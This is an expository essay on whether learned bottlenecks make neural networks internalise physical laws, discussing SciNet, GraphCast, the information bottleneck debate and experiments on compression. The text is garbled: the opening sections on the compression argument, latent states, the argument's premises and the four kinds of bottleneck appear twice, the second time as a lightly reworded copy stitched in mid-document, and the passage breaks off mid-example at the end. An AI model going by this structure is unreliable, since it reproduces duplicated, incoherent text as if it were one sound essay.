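# Do learned bottlenecks make neural networks internalise physical structure?

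## The argument that compression teaches physics

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. To train it, a computer runs the function on many examples, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights step by step to lower the average error. In *Machine learning and the physical sciences*, Carleo, Cirac and colleagues (2019) single out the generalisation error, the network's error on examples not used in training, as the most important measure.

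This procedure makes no explicit use of physics. Yet networks trained on records of past weather now match, and sometimes exceed, the accuracy of programs that solve equations of atmospheric motion (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025, *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*). One popular argument that such networks have learned the physics is based on compression. On this view, a network that must squeeze its data through a constraint and still predict well has room only for the rule that produced the data.

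A bottleneck here means any limit on what a network can carry or store. Physical structure means a system's state variables (the quantities that determine its future, such as a pendulum's angle and angular velocity) and the laws and causal relations that generate the data. Whether bottlenecks make networks internalise physical structure depends a good deal on the kind of bottleneck and on what counts as internalising.

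### Encoders, decoders and latent states

Suppose a physicist watches a particle move at constant speed and notes its position at many moments. She can replace the notes with two numbers, the starting position and the speed, because they are enough to work out where the particle will be at any later time. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) built SciNet, a neural network that follows this pattern. Its encoder turns the observations into a short list of numbers, which its decoder uses to answer a question such as "where is the particle at time t?"

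The short list is a latent state, which in any network means the list of numbers that represents the input at some internal layer. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together so that the decoder's output reproduces the encoder's input. SciNet differs in that its latent state only has to hold the information needed to answer the questions. The information kept by a bottleneck therefore depends on the task as well as on the world. For example, if every question were about the particle's colour, the latent state would not have to include the particle's speed.

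AI weather models have a similar structure. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026) describes it for Google DeepMind's GraphCast. The model takes as input the state of the atmosphere at two times six hours apart. An encoder maps these onto a latent state, sixteen processing blocks each add a correction to it, and a decoder turns the result into a forecast for six hours ahead.

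Latent states are hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually use a probe, a simple model (often just a weighted sum) trained to predict a known quantity from the latent state. They commonly score it by R², which is 1 when the probe recovers the quantity exactly and 0 when it does no better than always guessing the average. A probe can only test for quantities the researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder avoids that limitation. It is a second network that rewrites a latent state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. MacMillan and Ouellette trained one on GraphCast that rewrote each list of 512 numbers as a sum of at most 32 directions out of 4,096. Each direction is called a feature, and the researcher proposes a meaning for it by looking at what activates it. Researchers can also intervene by changing the network's input or latent state and observing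 what changes in the output.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The data come from a compact law, that is, a few state variables and a rule for how they change.
2. The shortest description of the data that still predicts them is that law.
3. Training under a constraint finds that description.
4. So a network that predicts well under a constraint contains the law.

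People seldom state the argument in this form, but versions of it are common. OpenAI's *Generative models*, a blog post of June 2016, observed that image-generating networks have far fewer parameters than the amount of data they are trained on, and concluded that they are "forced to discover and efficiently internalize the essence of the data". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, went further in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that predicting the next token (a word or piece of one) well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that ...", because one cannot compress the statistics of text without understanding what in the world produces them. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports a talk in which he based a theory of learning without labels on the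 idea that good compressors can become good predictors.

The link between compression and prediction is less controversial than the further claim that compression leads a model to learn "the underlying reality". OpenAI's own example shows the gap between the two. In its post, OpenAI expects a compressed image model to learn first that neighbouring pixels tend to share a colour and that pictures contain horizontal and vertical edges. These regularities are real and save a lot of space, but they are not laws of optics.

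Weather forecasting supplies a more careful version of the argument. MacMillan and Ouellette infer from the accuracy and low running time of GraphCast and similar models that they "must have leveraged some reduced-order model", which is a smaller set of variables and rules that stands in for the full equations. This modest inference seems right, perhaps almost by definition, since a model that produces a good forecast with a fraction of the usual computation must have found a simpler method. But that method could consist of physical variables and laws, or of a large stock of useful shortcuts, and speed and accuracy do not show which. MacMillan and Ouellette themselves treat it as an open question whether such models encode laws of physics. The survey *World Models* (2026) is less cautious, and presents the conclusion as a description of how the models work when it says that the rule by which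 they step from one state to the next "implicitly captures the governing fluid dynamics".

The argument's premises need different kinds of evidence. One premise is that the data come from a compact law. This is true of a simulated pendulum because the experimenter wrote the law. The atmosphere also obeys known equations, but weather models usually learn from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based forecast model, so the data partly reflect that model. Protein sequences and ordinary video have much messier origins. Researchers can test this premise using theory about how much a sufficient description must contain and by examining the training data closely.

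The premise that the shortest predictive description is the law faces a different difficulty, because descriptions can tie for shortest. Consider a planet moving in a plane around a sun of fixed mass. Newton's description uses four numbers for the planet's position and velocity, plus a force law. Kepler's also uses four numbers, for the size, elongation and orientation of an ellipse and the planet's place on it, plus a rule for moving along the curve. Counting variables does not favour either, although only Newton's involves a force. Theoretical work on identifiability (whether data and assumptions single out one description, up to harmless relabelling) addresses this premise, as do experiments in which more than one compact description would predict well.

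Training might also fail to find a short description that exists. Experiments on systems with known physics test this most directly, because the experimenter can compare what the network stores with what it should store. Comparisons between separately trained models are also relevant. If training reliably finds the shortest description, different networks should end up with the same one, though they could also agree on something that is not the law. Evidence from outside physics is mixed. Some networks first memorise their training examples, with very poor accuracy on anything else, and generalise only much later, a phenomenon known as grokking. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* tracked the complexity of such networks, using a measure based on lossy compression, and found that it rose during memorisation and fell as they generalised, which fits at least a weak form of the premise. However,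 Arora stresses in *Compression Approaches to Generalization Questions in Deep Learning* that networks with far more parameters than data points, large enough to fit random data, outperform smaller ones. These networks had room to memorise but generalised anyway, so "forced" is too strong a word, since a shortage of parameters did not push them towards a general rule.

The remaining kinds of evidence test the conclusion directly. They include studies of the internals of weather models, forecasts from altered atmospheres, forecasts of unprecedented weather, and tests of protein and video models on altered or impossible inputs. A clear failure in one of these tests means that at least one premise is false for that network, but doesn't show which one.

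### Four kinds of bottleneck

The word "constraint" in the argument covers at least four different things.

Iten and colleagues gave SciNet, a network with few latent variables, the positions of a damped pendulum over time. It stored the frequency in one latent variable and the damping in another, and left the rest at zero.

A network's latent state can hold limited information, however many numbers it contains. Adding noise to each number limits the information because only coarse differences remain distinguishable. For example, *Variational lossy autoencoder* (2016) describes an image model whose latent code keeps the global structure of a picture and discards the detailed texture. For a photograph of a sheep in a field, the code would keep the outline of the sheep and lose the blades of grass.

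A network may be much smaller than the data it learns from. In OpenAI's example, a network with about 100 megabytes of weights learns from 200 gigabytes of pixels, roughly two thousand times as much.

A network can also be limited to a short input history. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict a planet's next position from its last two positions, or from as many as a hundred. Two positions are enough to estimate where the planet is and how fast it is moving, but they cover very little of the orbit.

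These four limits act on different things, so pooling their results is a problem, and I think it happens in most loose versions of the compression argument. The number of latent variables restricts how many quantities pass through the network for each input, and noise restricts how precisely they pass. The number of parameters restricts what the network can remember across the whole dataset, but the network can still pass every detail of a particular input. A short history restricts the evidence available for a prediction but does not limit what the network can remember.

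## The argument that compression teaches physics

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. To train it, a computer runs the function on many examples, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average error. In *Machine learning and the physical sciences*, Carleo, Cirac and colleagues (2019) identify the generalisation error, which measures how well the network does on examples left out of training, as the most important measure.

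This procedure includes no explicit physics. Yet *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) notes that networks trained on records of past weather now match, and sometimes exceed, the accuracy of programs that solve equations of atmospheric motion. This raises the question of whether such networks learned the physics during training. One popular argument that they did holds that a network that must compress its data through some constraint and still predict well has room only for the rule that produced the data.

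A bottleneck here is any limit on what a network can carry or store. Physical structure means a system's state variables (the quantities that determine its future, such as a pendulum's angle and angular velocity) together with the laws and causal relations that generate the data. Whether bottlenecks make networks internalise physical structure depends a good deal on the type of bottleneck and on what counts as internalising.

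### Encoders, decoders and latent states

A physicist who notes the position of a particle at many moments as it moves at constant speed can replace her notes with two numbers, the starting position and the speed, because they are enough to work out where the particle will be at any later time. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) describes SciNet, a network built on this pattern. SciNet's encoder turns the observations into a short list of numbers. Its decoder takes that list and a question, such as "where is the particle at time t?", and produces the answer.

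The short list is a latent state, which in any network means the list of numbers that represents the input at some internal layer. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together so that the decoder's output reproduces the encoder's input. SciNet differs in that its latent state only needs to hold the information required to answer the questions. What a bottleneck preserves therefore depends on the task as well as on the world. For example, if every question were about the particle's colour, the encoder would not need to keep the particle's speed.

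AI weather models have a similar structure. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026) describes it for Google DeepMind's GraphCast. The model takes in the state of the atmosphere at two times six hours apart. An encoder maps these inputs to a latent state, sixteen processing blocks each add a correction to it, and a decoder turns the result into a forecast for six hours ahead.

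Latent states are hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually train a probe, a simple model (often just a weighted sum) that predicts a known quantity from the latent state. They commonly score it by R², which is 1 when the probe recovers the quantity exactly and 0 when it does no better than always guessing the average. A probe can only find quantities that researchers choose in advance. A sparse autoencoder, which doesn't require that choice, is a second network that rewrites a latent state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One that MacMillan and Ouellette trained on GraphCast rewrote lists of 512 numbers as sums of at most 32 directions out of 4,096. Each direction is called a feature, and the researcher proposes a meaning for it by looking at what activates it. Researchers can also intervene by changing the network's input or latent state and seeing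 what changes in the output.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The data come from a compact law, that is, a few state variables and a rule for how they change.
2. The shortest description of the data that still predicts them is that law.
3. Training under a constraint finds that description.
4. So a network that predicts well under a constraint contains the law.

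People seldom state the argument in this form, but versions of it are common. OpenAI's June 2016 blog post *Generative models* observed that the number of parameters in image-generating networks is far smaller than the amount of data used to train them, and concluded that the networks are "forced to discover and efficiently internalize the essence of the data". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, went further in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that predicting the next token (a word or piece of one) well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that ...". He reasoned that one cannot compress the statistics of text without understanding what in the world produces them. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports a talk in which he used the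 idea that good compressors can become good predictors to explain learning without labels.

The link between compression and prediction is less controversial than the step from prediction to "the underlying reality", and OpenAI's own illustration shows the gap. OpenAI expects a compressed image model to discover first that neighbouring pixels tend to share a colour and that pictures contain horizontal and vertical edges. These regularities are real and save a lot of space, but they are not laws of optics.

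MacMillan and Ouellette make a more careful version of the argument about weather forecasting. They write that GraphCast and models like it "must have leveraged some reduced-order model", and they infer this from the models' accuracy and speed. A reduced-order model is a smaller set of variables and rules that stands in for the full equations. This modest inference seems right, perhaps almost by definition, because a model that forecasts well with a fraction of the usual computation must have found a simpler procedure. But that procedure could consist of physical variables and laws or of many useful shortcuts, and speed and accuracy are not enough to establish which. MacMillan and Ouellette themselves leave open whether such models encode laws of physics. The survey *World Models* (2026) less cautiously describes the rule by which weather models step from one state to the next as one that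 "implicitly captures the governing fluid dynamics", which asserts the conclusion as if it were part of the definition.

Different evidence bears on different premises. The premise that the data come from a compact law can be tested with theory about how much a sufficient description must contain, and by closely examining the training data. It holds by construction for a simulated pendulum, because the experimenter wrote the law. The atmosphere also obeys known equations, but weather models usually learn from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based forecast model, so the data partly reflect the forecast model. Protein sequences and ordinary video have much messier origins.

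The premise that the shortest predictive description is the law faces a different difficulty, because descriptions can tie for shortest. For a planet moving in a plane around a sun of fixed mass, Newton's description needs four numbers, for the planet's position and velocity, and a force law. Kepler's also needs four numbers, for the size, elongation and orientation of an ellipse and the planet's place on it, and a rule for moving along the curve. Counting variables therefore favours neither, although only Newton's description involves a force. Theoretical work on identifiability (whether data and assumptions single out one description, up to harmless relabelling) addresses this premise, as do experiments in which more than one compact description would predict well.

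Training might also fail to find a short description that exists. Experiments on systems with known physics test this most directly, since the experimenter can compare what the network stores with what it should store. Comparisons between separately trained models are also relevant, because if training reliably finds the shortest description, different networks should end up with the same one. However, they could also end up with the same description without it being the physical law.

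Evidence from outside physics is mixed. In a phenomenon called grokking, some networks first memorise their training examples, with very poor accuracy on anything else, and only much later begin to generalise. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* tracked the complexity of such networks, using a measure based on lossy compression, and found that it rose during memorisation and fell as they generalised. That fits the premise, at least in a weak form. But Arora, in *Compression Approaches to Generalization Questions in Deep Learning*, stresses that networks with far more parameters than data points, large enough to fit random data, outperform smaller ones. "Forced" therefore looks too strong a word, because these networks had enough parameters to memorise their data and generalised anyway.

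The remaining kinds of evidence bear directly on the conclusion. They include studies of the internals of weather models, forecasts from altered atmospheres, forecasts of unprecedented weather, and tests of protein and video models on altered or impossible inputs. If a network clearly fails on any of these, at least one premise is false for that network, but the failure doesn't show which one.

### Four kinds of bottleneck

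The word "constraint" in the argument covers at least four different things.

Iten and colleagues gave SciNet, a network with few latent variables, the positions of a damped pendulum over time. SciNet stored the frequency in one latent variable and the damping in another, and left the rest at zero.

A network's latent state can be a long list of numbers and still hold limited information. Adding noise to each number limits the information because only large differences between values remain detectable. *Variational lossy autoencoder* (2016) describes an image model in which such a limit leads the latent code to keep the global structure of a picture and discard the detailed texture. For a photograph of a sheep in a field, the code would keep the outline of the sheep and lose the blades of grass.

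A network may have few parameters relative to the amount of data it is trained on. In OpenAI's example, about 100 megabytes of weights have to account for 200 gigabytes of pixel data, which is roughly two thousand times as large.

A network can also be limited to a short input history. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict a planet's next position from its last two positions, or from as many as a hundred. Two positions are enough to estimate where the planet is and how fast it is moving, but they cover very little of the orbit.

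Loose versions of the compression argument pool results across all of these limits, even though the limits act on different things. The number of latent variables restricts how many quantities pass through the network for each input, and noise restricts how precisely they pass. The number of parameters restricts what the network can store across the whole dataset, but the network can still pass on every detail of a particular input. A short history restricts the evidence available for a prediction but does not limit memory.

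A network can therefore be constrained in one respect but not in the others. SciNet's latent state is tiny, but its decoder can be made large enough to store something like a table of pendulum motions indexed by frequency and damping. *Joint Parameter Discovery and Generative Modeling of Dynamic Systems* (2021) accepts that the narrow layer encourages a minimal representation, but warns that SciNet has no built-in physical constraints and can make physically inconsistent predictions. Limiting the number of variables also does not guarantee a limit on information, because a single number of unlimited precision could in principle encode two quantities by interleaving their digits.

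The planetary experiments show that different constraints on a network can have different effects. With a history of two positions, Liu and colleagues could read the gravitational force out of the network almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). With a hundred positions, the score for force fell to about 0.9, and the network instead encoded the parameters of the ellipse (about 0.998) and predicted better. Adding noise to the input positions stopped small errors from growing until the predicted planet flew off, but it did not make the network encode the force when the history was long. In a simpler test on sine waves, they varied how many numbers the network used to represent each position. The representation improved up to about eight numbers and then hardly changed, so using fewer than eight made it worse. The benefit of a shorter history for recovering the force therefore does not generalise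 to a narrower representation.

### Four grades of internalisation

"Contains the law" is as ambiguous as "constraint". It can mean four things, which differ greatly in strength.

The weakest claim is that the structure can be read out of the network. To support it, a probe must recover the variable from latent states it was not trained on, and do so clearly better than from an untrained network of the same design. The comparison matters because some structure is already present in the input. MacMillan and Ouellette found daily and seasonal cycles even in features from a GraphCast with random weights. Even when a probe succeeds, the network may not use the variable. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, note that when several descriptions of the state can be recovered from the same latent state, a probe cannot show which one the network relies on.

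Showing that the network uses the structure is a stronger claim and requires an intervention. If a researcher increases the latent variable that supposedly represents a storm's strength, the forecast storm should strengthen, and its winds and pressure should change together as physics requires. MacMillan and Ouellette largely found this response when they changed one feature in GraphCast.

The structure may also carry over to new tasks, and Vafa and colleagues devised a test for this. They start with a hypothesis about the state, written as a map φ that assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. They then build many small artificial datasets in which the answer depends only on the state, y = g(φ(x)), with a different g for each. They retrain the network briefly on each dataset and examine its answers for inputs outside that dataset. In the simplest case, with finitely many states and yes-or-no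 answers, a network that has learned those states should give the same answer to two inputs in the same state, and often different answers to inputs in different states. The test measures the network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to favour some explanations over others that fit its data equally well. Their own orbit-predicting network was accurate even for solar systems it had not seen, but when they retrained it to output the force on a planet, the forces it produced followed no sensible law.

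The most demanding grade is that the structure holds beyond the training range. To show this, the network must accurately predict a case outside the range, or outside the combinations, that it saw in training, and somebody must know the right answer independently. Examples include a storm stronger than any in the record, or a planet under a different strength of gravity. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network with the mechanism, as opposed to a fitted curve, would pass such tests. Sutskever later told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which is in tension with the idea that good prediction already amounts to understanding.

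Meeting a stronger grade does not guarantee meeting the weaker ones. A network could behave correctly outside its training range while storing the relevant variable in a form too tangled for a simple probe to detect. Still, the common error is to infer too much from a successful probe. Such a result is fairly easy to obtain and supports only the weakest grade, but a reader who hears that a network "has learned the physics" will usually expect it to cope with conditions it has never met.

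### Three possibilities for weather models

Beylich and colleagues name three possibilities for what weather models do. The pessimistic one is that the models only interpolate statistically among situations in their training data. They may instead implicitly solve the known physical equations, or they may encode a new representation of physics that meteorologists could learn from once they understood it.

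The grades help to separate these possibilities, though not cleanly. A model that solves the known equations should pass at every grade, including beyond the training range. An interpolating model should do well within the range and worse outside it, but it might still have and use a readable storm feature, because storms are a convenient unit for interpolation. A new representation is the hardest to recognise. It could work on new tasks and in unfamiliar conditions even if probes for textbook quantities found little, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the physics is absent. A single model may also combine approaches, using something close to the known equations for common large-scale flow and interpolating for rare events.

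Compression rules out only some explanations of how a network predicts. GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters, far too few to store forty years of global weather verbatim, so it cannot rely on a literal table of past cases. It could still interpolate among compressed patterns. And if the known equations and a new representation of physics were about equally short and predicted equally well, compression would give no reason to think the network had learned one rather than the other.

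## How much a minimal description must contain

The compression argument rests on the assumption that the shortest description that still predicts the data is the physical law. Information theory makes part of this assumption precise by specifying what the smallest latent state that predicts well must contain.

### The information bottleneck

The mutual information of two quantities, written I(X;Y), is the average number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. If X is the roll of a fair die and Y is whether the roll was odd or even, I(X;Y) is 1 bit. If X and Y are independent, I(X;Y) is zero.

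Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used mutual information to define what is relevant in a signal. In one of their examples, the relevant information in a picture of a face is whatever the picture reveals about the person's name. They then looked for a short code for the picture that preserves as much of that information as possible. If X is the input, Y the target and Z the code (in a network, the latent state), the task is to choose the encoder that minimises

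I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y).

The first term, I(X;Z), is the information that the latent state holds about the input, useful or not. I(Z;Y) is the information it holds about the target. The weight β determines how the two are traded off, with one bit about the target counting as much as β bits about the input. When β is below 1, the best latent state holds no information, because each bit about the target requires at least one bit about the input. Both quantities grow as β rises, as *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) explains, but only up to a limit. The encoder receives only X, so Z cannot hold more information about the target than X does.

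A summary that reaches this ceiling, where I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), is a sufficient statistic. The minimal sufficient statistic is the one with the smallest I(X;Z). The ideal solution approaches it as β becomes very large, since even a tiny loss of information about the target then outweighs any reduction in I(X;Z).

The minimal sufficient statistic gives two inputs the same latent state exactly when they lead to the same probabilities for the target Y. Merging such inputs uses fewer bits and loses no information about Y. If the probabilities differ, merging the inputs mixes two different predictions and lowers I(Z;Y) below its maximum. The ideal latent state therefore keeps all the information in the input that bears on the target and discards the rest.

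Let X be a record of a system's past and Y its whole future. The minimal sufficient statistic then merges all pasts that lead to the same future. For a particle moving at constant speed, it merges records that share a starting position and a speed. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, connect the bottleneck to an older theory of prediction that groups pasts in this way. This is probably the best theoretical support for the compression argument. If the target is rich enough, an ideal encoder discards everything useless for prediction and keeps the state variables.

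However, the result concerns the state and places almost no constraint on the law. The objective penalises information in the latent state but not the complexity of the decoder, which must contain the rule for making predictions, so a lookup table scores as well as Newton's law. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) acknowledge a version of this problem in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. Mutual information stays the same under any shuffling of the input patterns, so by itself it cannot distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one. Their remedy is to add a little noise to the rule, so that the probabilities of the answers reflect how close an input is to the boundary between them. Mutual information is also unchanged by reversible relabelling, so it cannot distinguish Newton's four numbers for a planet from Kepler's.

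Exact solutions are also rare. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby write that exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for very special distributions. One can always define the grouping described above, but in most real problems no two inputs support precisely the same prediction, so the encoder has nothing to merge. Two atmospheres that differ by one gust of wind have slightly different futures. In practice β is finite and the encoder merges inputs whose predictions are nearly alike. The optimal encoder assigns input x to code z with probability

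p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)]),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the prediction made from z fits the true probabilities given x. The details that go first are those that change the target least, and these may or may not be the details a physicist considers minor.

### Counting latent variables

The bottleneck objective measures information in bits, whereas physicists usually count variables. One number of unlimited precision can encode several others, so Iten and colleagues also required SciNet's decoder to be smooth, meaning that its answers change without jumps or corners as the latent variables change. This let them prove a theorem about how many latent variables the network needs.

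In the theorem, a dataset's degrees of freedom depend on the questions asked. A dataset has at least n degrees of freedom if it contains an n-dimensional family of observations and the answers to a finite list of questions identify each member of the family. The mapping between observations and answers must be smooth in both directions. For the particle at constant speed, it is enough to ask where the particle is at time 0 and at time 1. The two answers fix its starting position and speed, so there are at least two degrees of freedom. According to the theorem, a latent state needs at least n variables for a smooth decoder to answer every question correctly from it.

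The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one latent variable were enough for the particle. As that variable changes, the decoder's pair of answers traces a smooth curve in the plane, which has no area. But the starting position and speed can vary independently, so the correct pairs fill an area, and the decoder must miss almost all of them. Sard's theorem extends this to any number of dimensions. The proof requires smoothness because some infinitely jagged continuous curves pass through every point of a square.

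Iten and colleagues summarise their result by saying that the number of latent variables equals the number of relevant degrees of freedom, but for general questions they prove only that it cannot be smaller. They prove equality for autoencoders. If a smooth function of d underlying factors generated the data, the encoder can recover a set of factors that would produce the observation and the decoder can apply the function to them, so d latent variables are enough.

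Even this equality holds only for an idealised encoder, whose output may jump from one value to another, whereas ordinary networks are continuous. A pendulum that can swing right over the top, for example, has one degree of freedom, its angle, but no continuous encoder can map a full circle to a single number without giving two different angles the same value. A network would need a second number, or would make errors near some angle. Finding two useful latent variables therefore does not by itself show that the system has two degrees of freedom.

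### Causes that compression discards

Suppose two people push a sledge along a straight track with forces x1 and x2, and the target is the sledge's acceleration. The acceleration depends only on x1 + x2, so the minimal sufficient statistic is the sum. If each force is a whole number from 1 to 6 and all pairs are equally likely, as with two dice, then recording the pair takes about 5.17 bits and recording the sum about 3.27. The ideal encoder saves 1.9 bits per example without losing accuracy.

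This example partly supports the compression argument. No one programmed the encoder to add, yet the objective leads it to the total force, which is the physically meaningful quantity, up to relabelling. If the input also included the colour of each person's gloves, the encoder would discard the colour. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby note that when the probability of an answer depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, that sum is the sufficient statistic, however many inputs there are. In one of SciNet's tests, a single latent variable held the total angular momentum of two colliding particles.

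But the latent state does not preserve the separate forces. Forces of 5 and 2 produce the same latent state as forces of 3 and 4, so nobody can work out from it which person is pushing harder, or what would happen if the first person let go. A total of 7 is compatible with any force from 1 to 6 by the second person. More data or better training would not help, because a latent state that kept both forces would score worse on the objective.

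Now suppose the two people push on opposite sides of the sledge and the target also includes how fast it turns, which depends on x1 − x2. The sum and the difference together determine both forces, so the ideal latent state must preserve both, and its degrees of freedom rise from one to two. This increase comes entirely from the new target, since the physical system is the same. The network could still store the sum and the difference, or some other reversible mixture, instead of one force per variable. The objective also doesn't indicate that the pushes cause the motion rather than the other way round.

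### Does ordinary training compress?

So far the theory describes the best solution to an objective that most networks are not trained on. Ordinary training lowers the prediction error without penalising I(X;Z), so a network could carry its entire input to the last layer and ignore the irrelevant part there. If training compresses the input anyway, the premise that training finds the shortest description becomes much more plausible.

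Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that it does. Their networks had up to seven hidden layers, which narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, and learned to classify 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs. The correct answer did not change when the pattern rotated, so the patterns fell into 64 groups and an ideal latent state needed at most 6 bits instead of 12. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from random starting weights, with no explicit penalty on complexity, and estimated I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) for every layer during training. The layers gained information about the target during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over the thousands of passes that followed.

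Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression phase to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. Once the error is small, the updates are mostly noise and the weights drift among settings that predict about equally well. They argued that this drift erases whatever information about the input the network does not need. They believed this was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting, and concluded that deep learning finds "approximate minimal sufficient statistics". When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, however, the compression phase also removed information about the target.

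Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the compression phase and then changed the activation function, which turns a neuron's summed input into its output. The original networks used tanh, which squashes outputs into the range from −1 to 1. With ReLU, a more common function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged, the ReLU layers' information about the input only rose.

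Saxe and colleagues traced the difference to how both teams estimated information, by sorting each neuron's output into bins. As training makes the weights larger, tanh outputs pile up near −1 and 1. Most then land in two bins, and the estimate drops towards 1 bit per neuron. ReLU outputs have no upper limit and keep spreading out. Saxe and colleagues also trained networks on the whole dataset at each step, which removes the randomness. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before, which is strong evidence against the proposed mechanism. Compression did not predict generalisation either. Some linear networks generalised well without compressing, while tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed and still overfitted.

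In another experiment, more relevant to physics, they gave a linear network 30 inputs that affected the target and 70 that did not. There was no overall compression phase, but information about the 70 irrelevant inputs grew at first, then fell while the network was still learning to use the other 30. So a network can discard irrelevant details even while its total information about the input rises. The compression argument depends more on this selective loss than on a fall in total information.

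### The problem of measurement

A standard network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same latent state. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that I(X;Z), the quantity in dispute, is therefore infinite when the inputs are continuous and the network uses a function such as tanh. With a finite list of inputs it is constant, because distinct inputs almost always produce at least slightly different latent states. For the 4,096 patterns, the true value is 12 bits throughout training, so the rises and falls in the earlier plots of tanh networks were artefacts of the bins.

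Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every hidden neuron as the network ran, to make I(X;Z) a meaningful quantity. A network for recognising handwritten digits made about 50 errors on validation images both without noise and with a little noise, but about 2,200 at the highest noise level. In the noisy networks, I(X;Z) sometimes fell during training, and its changes always followed clustering. Clustering happens when inputs with the same label move so close together that the noise makes them hard to tell apart. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the older binned estimates had been measuring clustering too.

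Clustering makes sense for a classifier, which can treat all pictures of a seven alike. The equivalent is less clear for a network that predicts a pendulum's next position or tomorrow's temperatures, because different states usually require different outputs. Most of the experiments in this dispute used classifiers, so they are weak evidence either way about physical forecasting.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

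Later work has often found compression but has not restored the general claim. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported compression in networks without saturating functions like tanh, and more compression when training penalised large weights. But only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reviews conflicting results, including an analysis that found both phases in VGG16, a large image classifier.

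The cleanest recent test is *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026). Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks whose measured layers output only 0s and 1s, which makes I(X;Z) finite. In a large majority of experiments, the information about the input ended at least a quarter below its peak. But the rank correlation between retained information and accuracy ranged from −0.76, where compressed networks did better, to 0.86, where they did worse. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a latent state can shrink by losing irrelevant details or by losing what the task needs, and that the number of bits is not enough to tell which has happened.

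Their method also shows how hard it is to measure I(X;Z) in large networks. With 10,000 samples, their estimates are reliable only for layers of up to about ten binary neurons. For a layer of eight neurons with 8-bit outputs, they calculate that a reliable estimate would take about 10³⁵ samples. Measuring I(X;Z) directly in a network like GraphCast, with 512 numbers in each list, is therefore far from feasible.

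Theorists now tend to look for the conditions under which compression occurs. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) derives the late phase from a shrinking spread among latent states of the same class, which fits the clustering account. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) proposes that compression comes mainly from the architecture, and cites an argument by Schiemer and Ye that it appears only with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. These accounts differ on the cause, but under any of them, long training alone is not enough reason to assume that a network compresses, so someone has to build in the constraint or check for its effects.

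In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) fed simulated chaotic systems, each with three state variables, into a fixed random network of 500 units. They added a trained bottleneck layer that reduced the units' activity to ten numbers, from which a simple readout predicted the next input. They distinguish two kinds of compression. In parameter-space compression, networks with different settings arrive at latent states that carry the same information about the true state. In state-space compression, the latent state becomes better at predicting its own future, relative to what the 500 units predict individually. Neither is a fall in I(X;Z), so the experiment does not settle the older dispute.

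Parameter-space compression rose first, reaching half of its total increase by about the eighth pass through the data. State-space compression initially fell, then reached half of its later rise by about the fortieth pass. Rajpal and Goodman also trained control networks on targets that were either shuffled in time or taken from a different sequence. Parameter-space compression still rose in these controls, from about 0.78 to 0.85, but it reached 0.96 with the real targets, on a scale where 1 means that the latent state carries no detectable trace of the network's settings. State-space compression recovered only with the real targets.

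The controls are the most useful part of the experiment for the compression argument. All of the networks had the same ten-number bottleneck, but only those with a real sequence to predict developed the self-predictive latent state expected of a network tracking a physical system. The early growth in agreement between networks did not require learnable dynamics. The evidence comes from one small architecture, and the state-space measure stayed negative throughout, so only its changes are informative. Still, the results suggest that a narrow layer does little by itself and that the prediction task determines much of what the layer encodes.

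## Why compression alone does not pick out causes

A frictionless pendulum has two state variables, its angle θ and its angular velocity ω, so two latent variables are enough to predict its motion. They do not have to be θ and ω. Treating both as plain numbers, a network could instead store

u = θ + ω and v = θ − ω.

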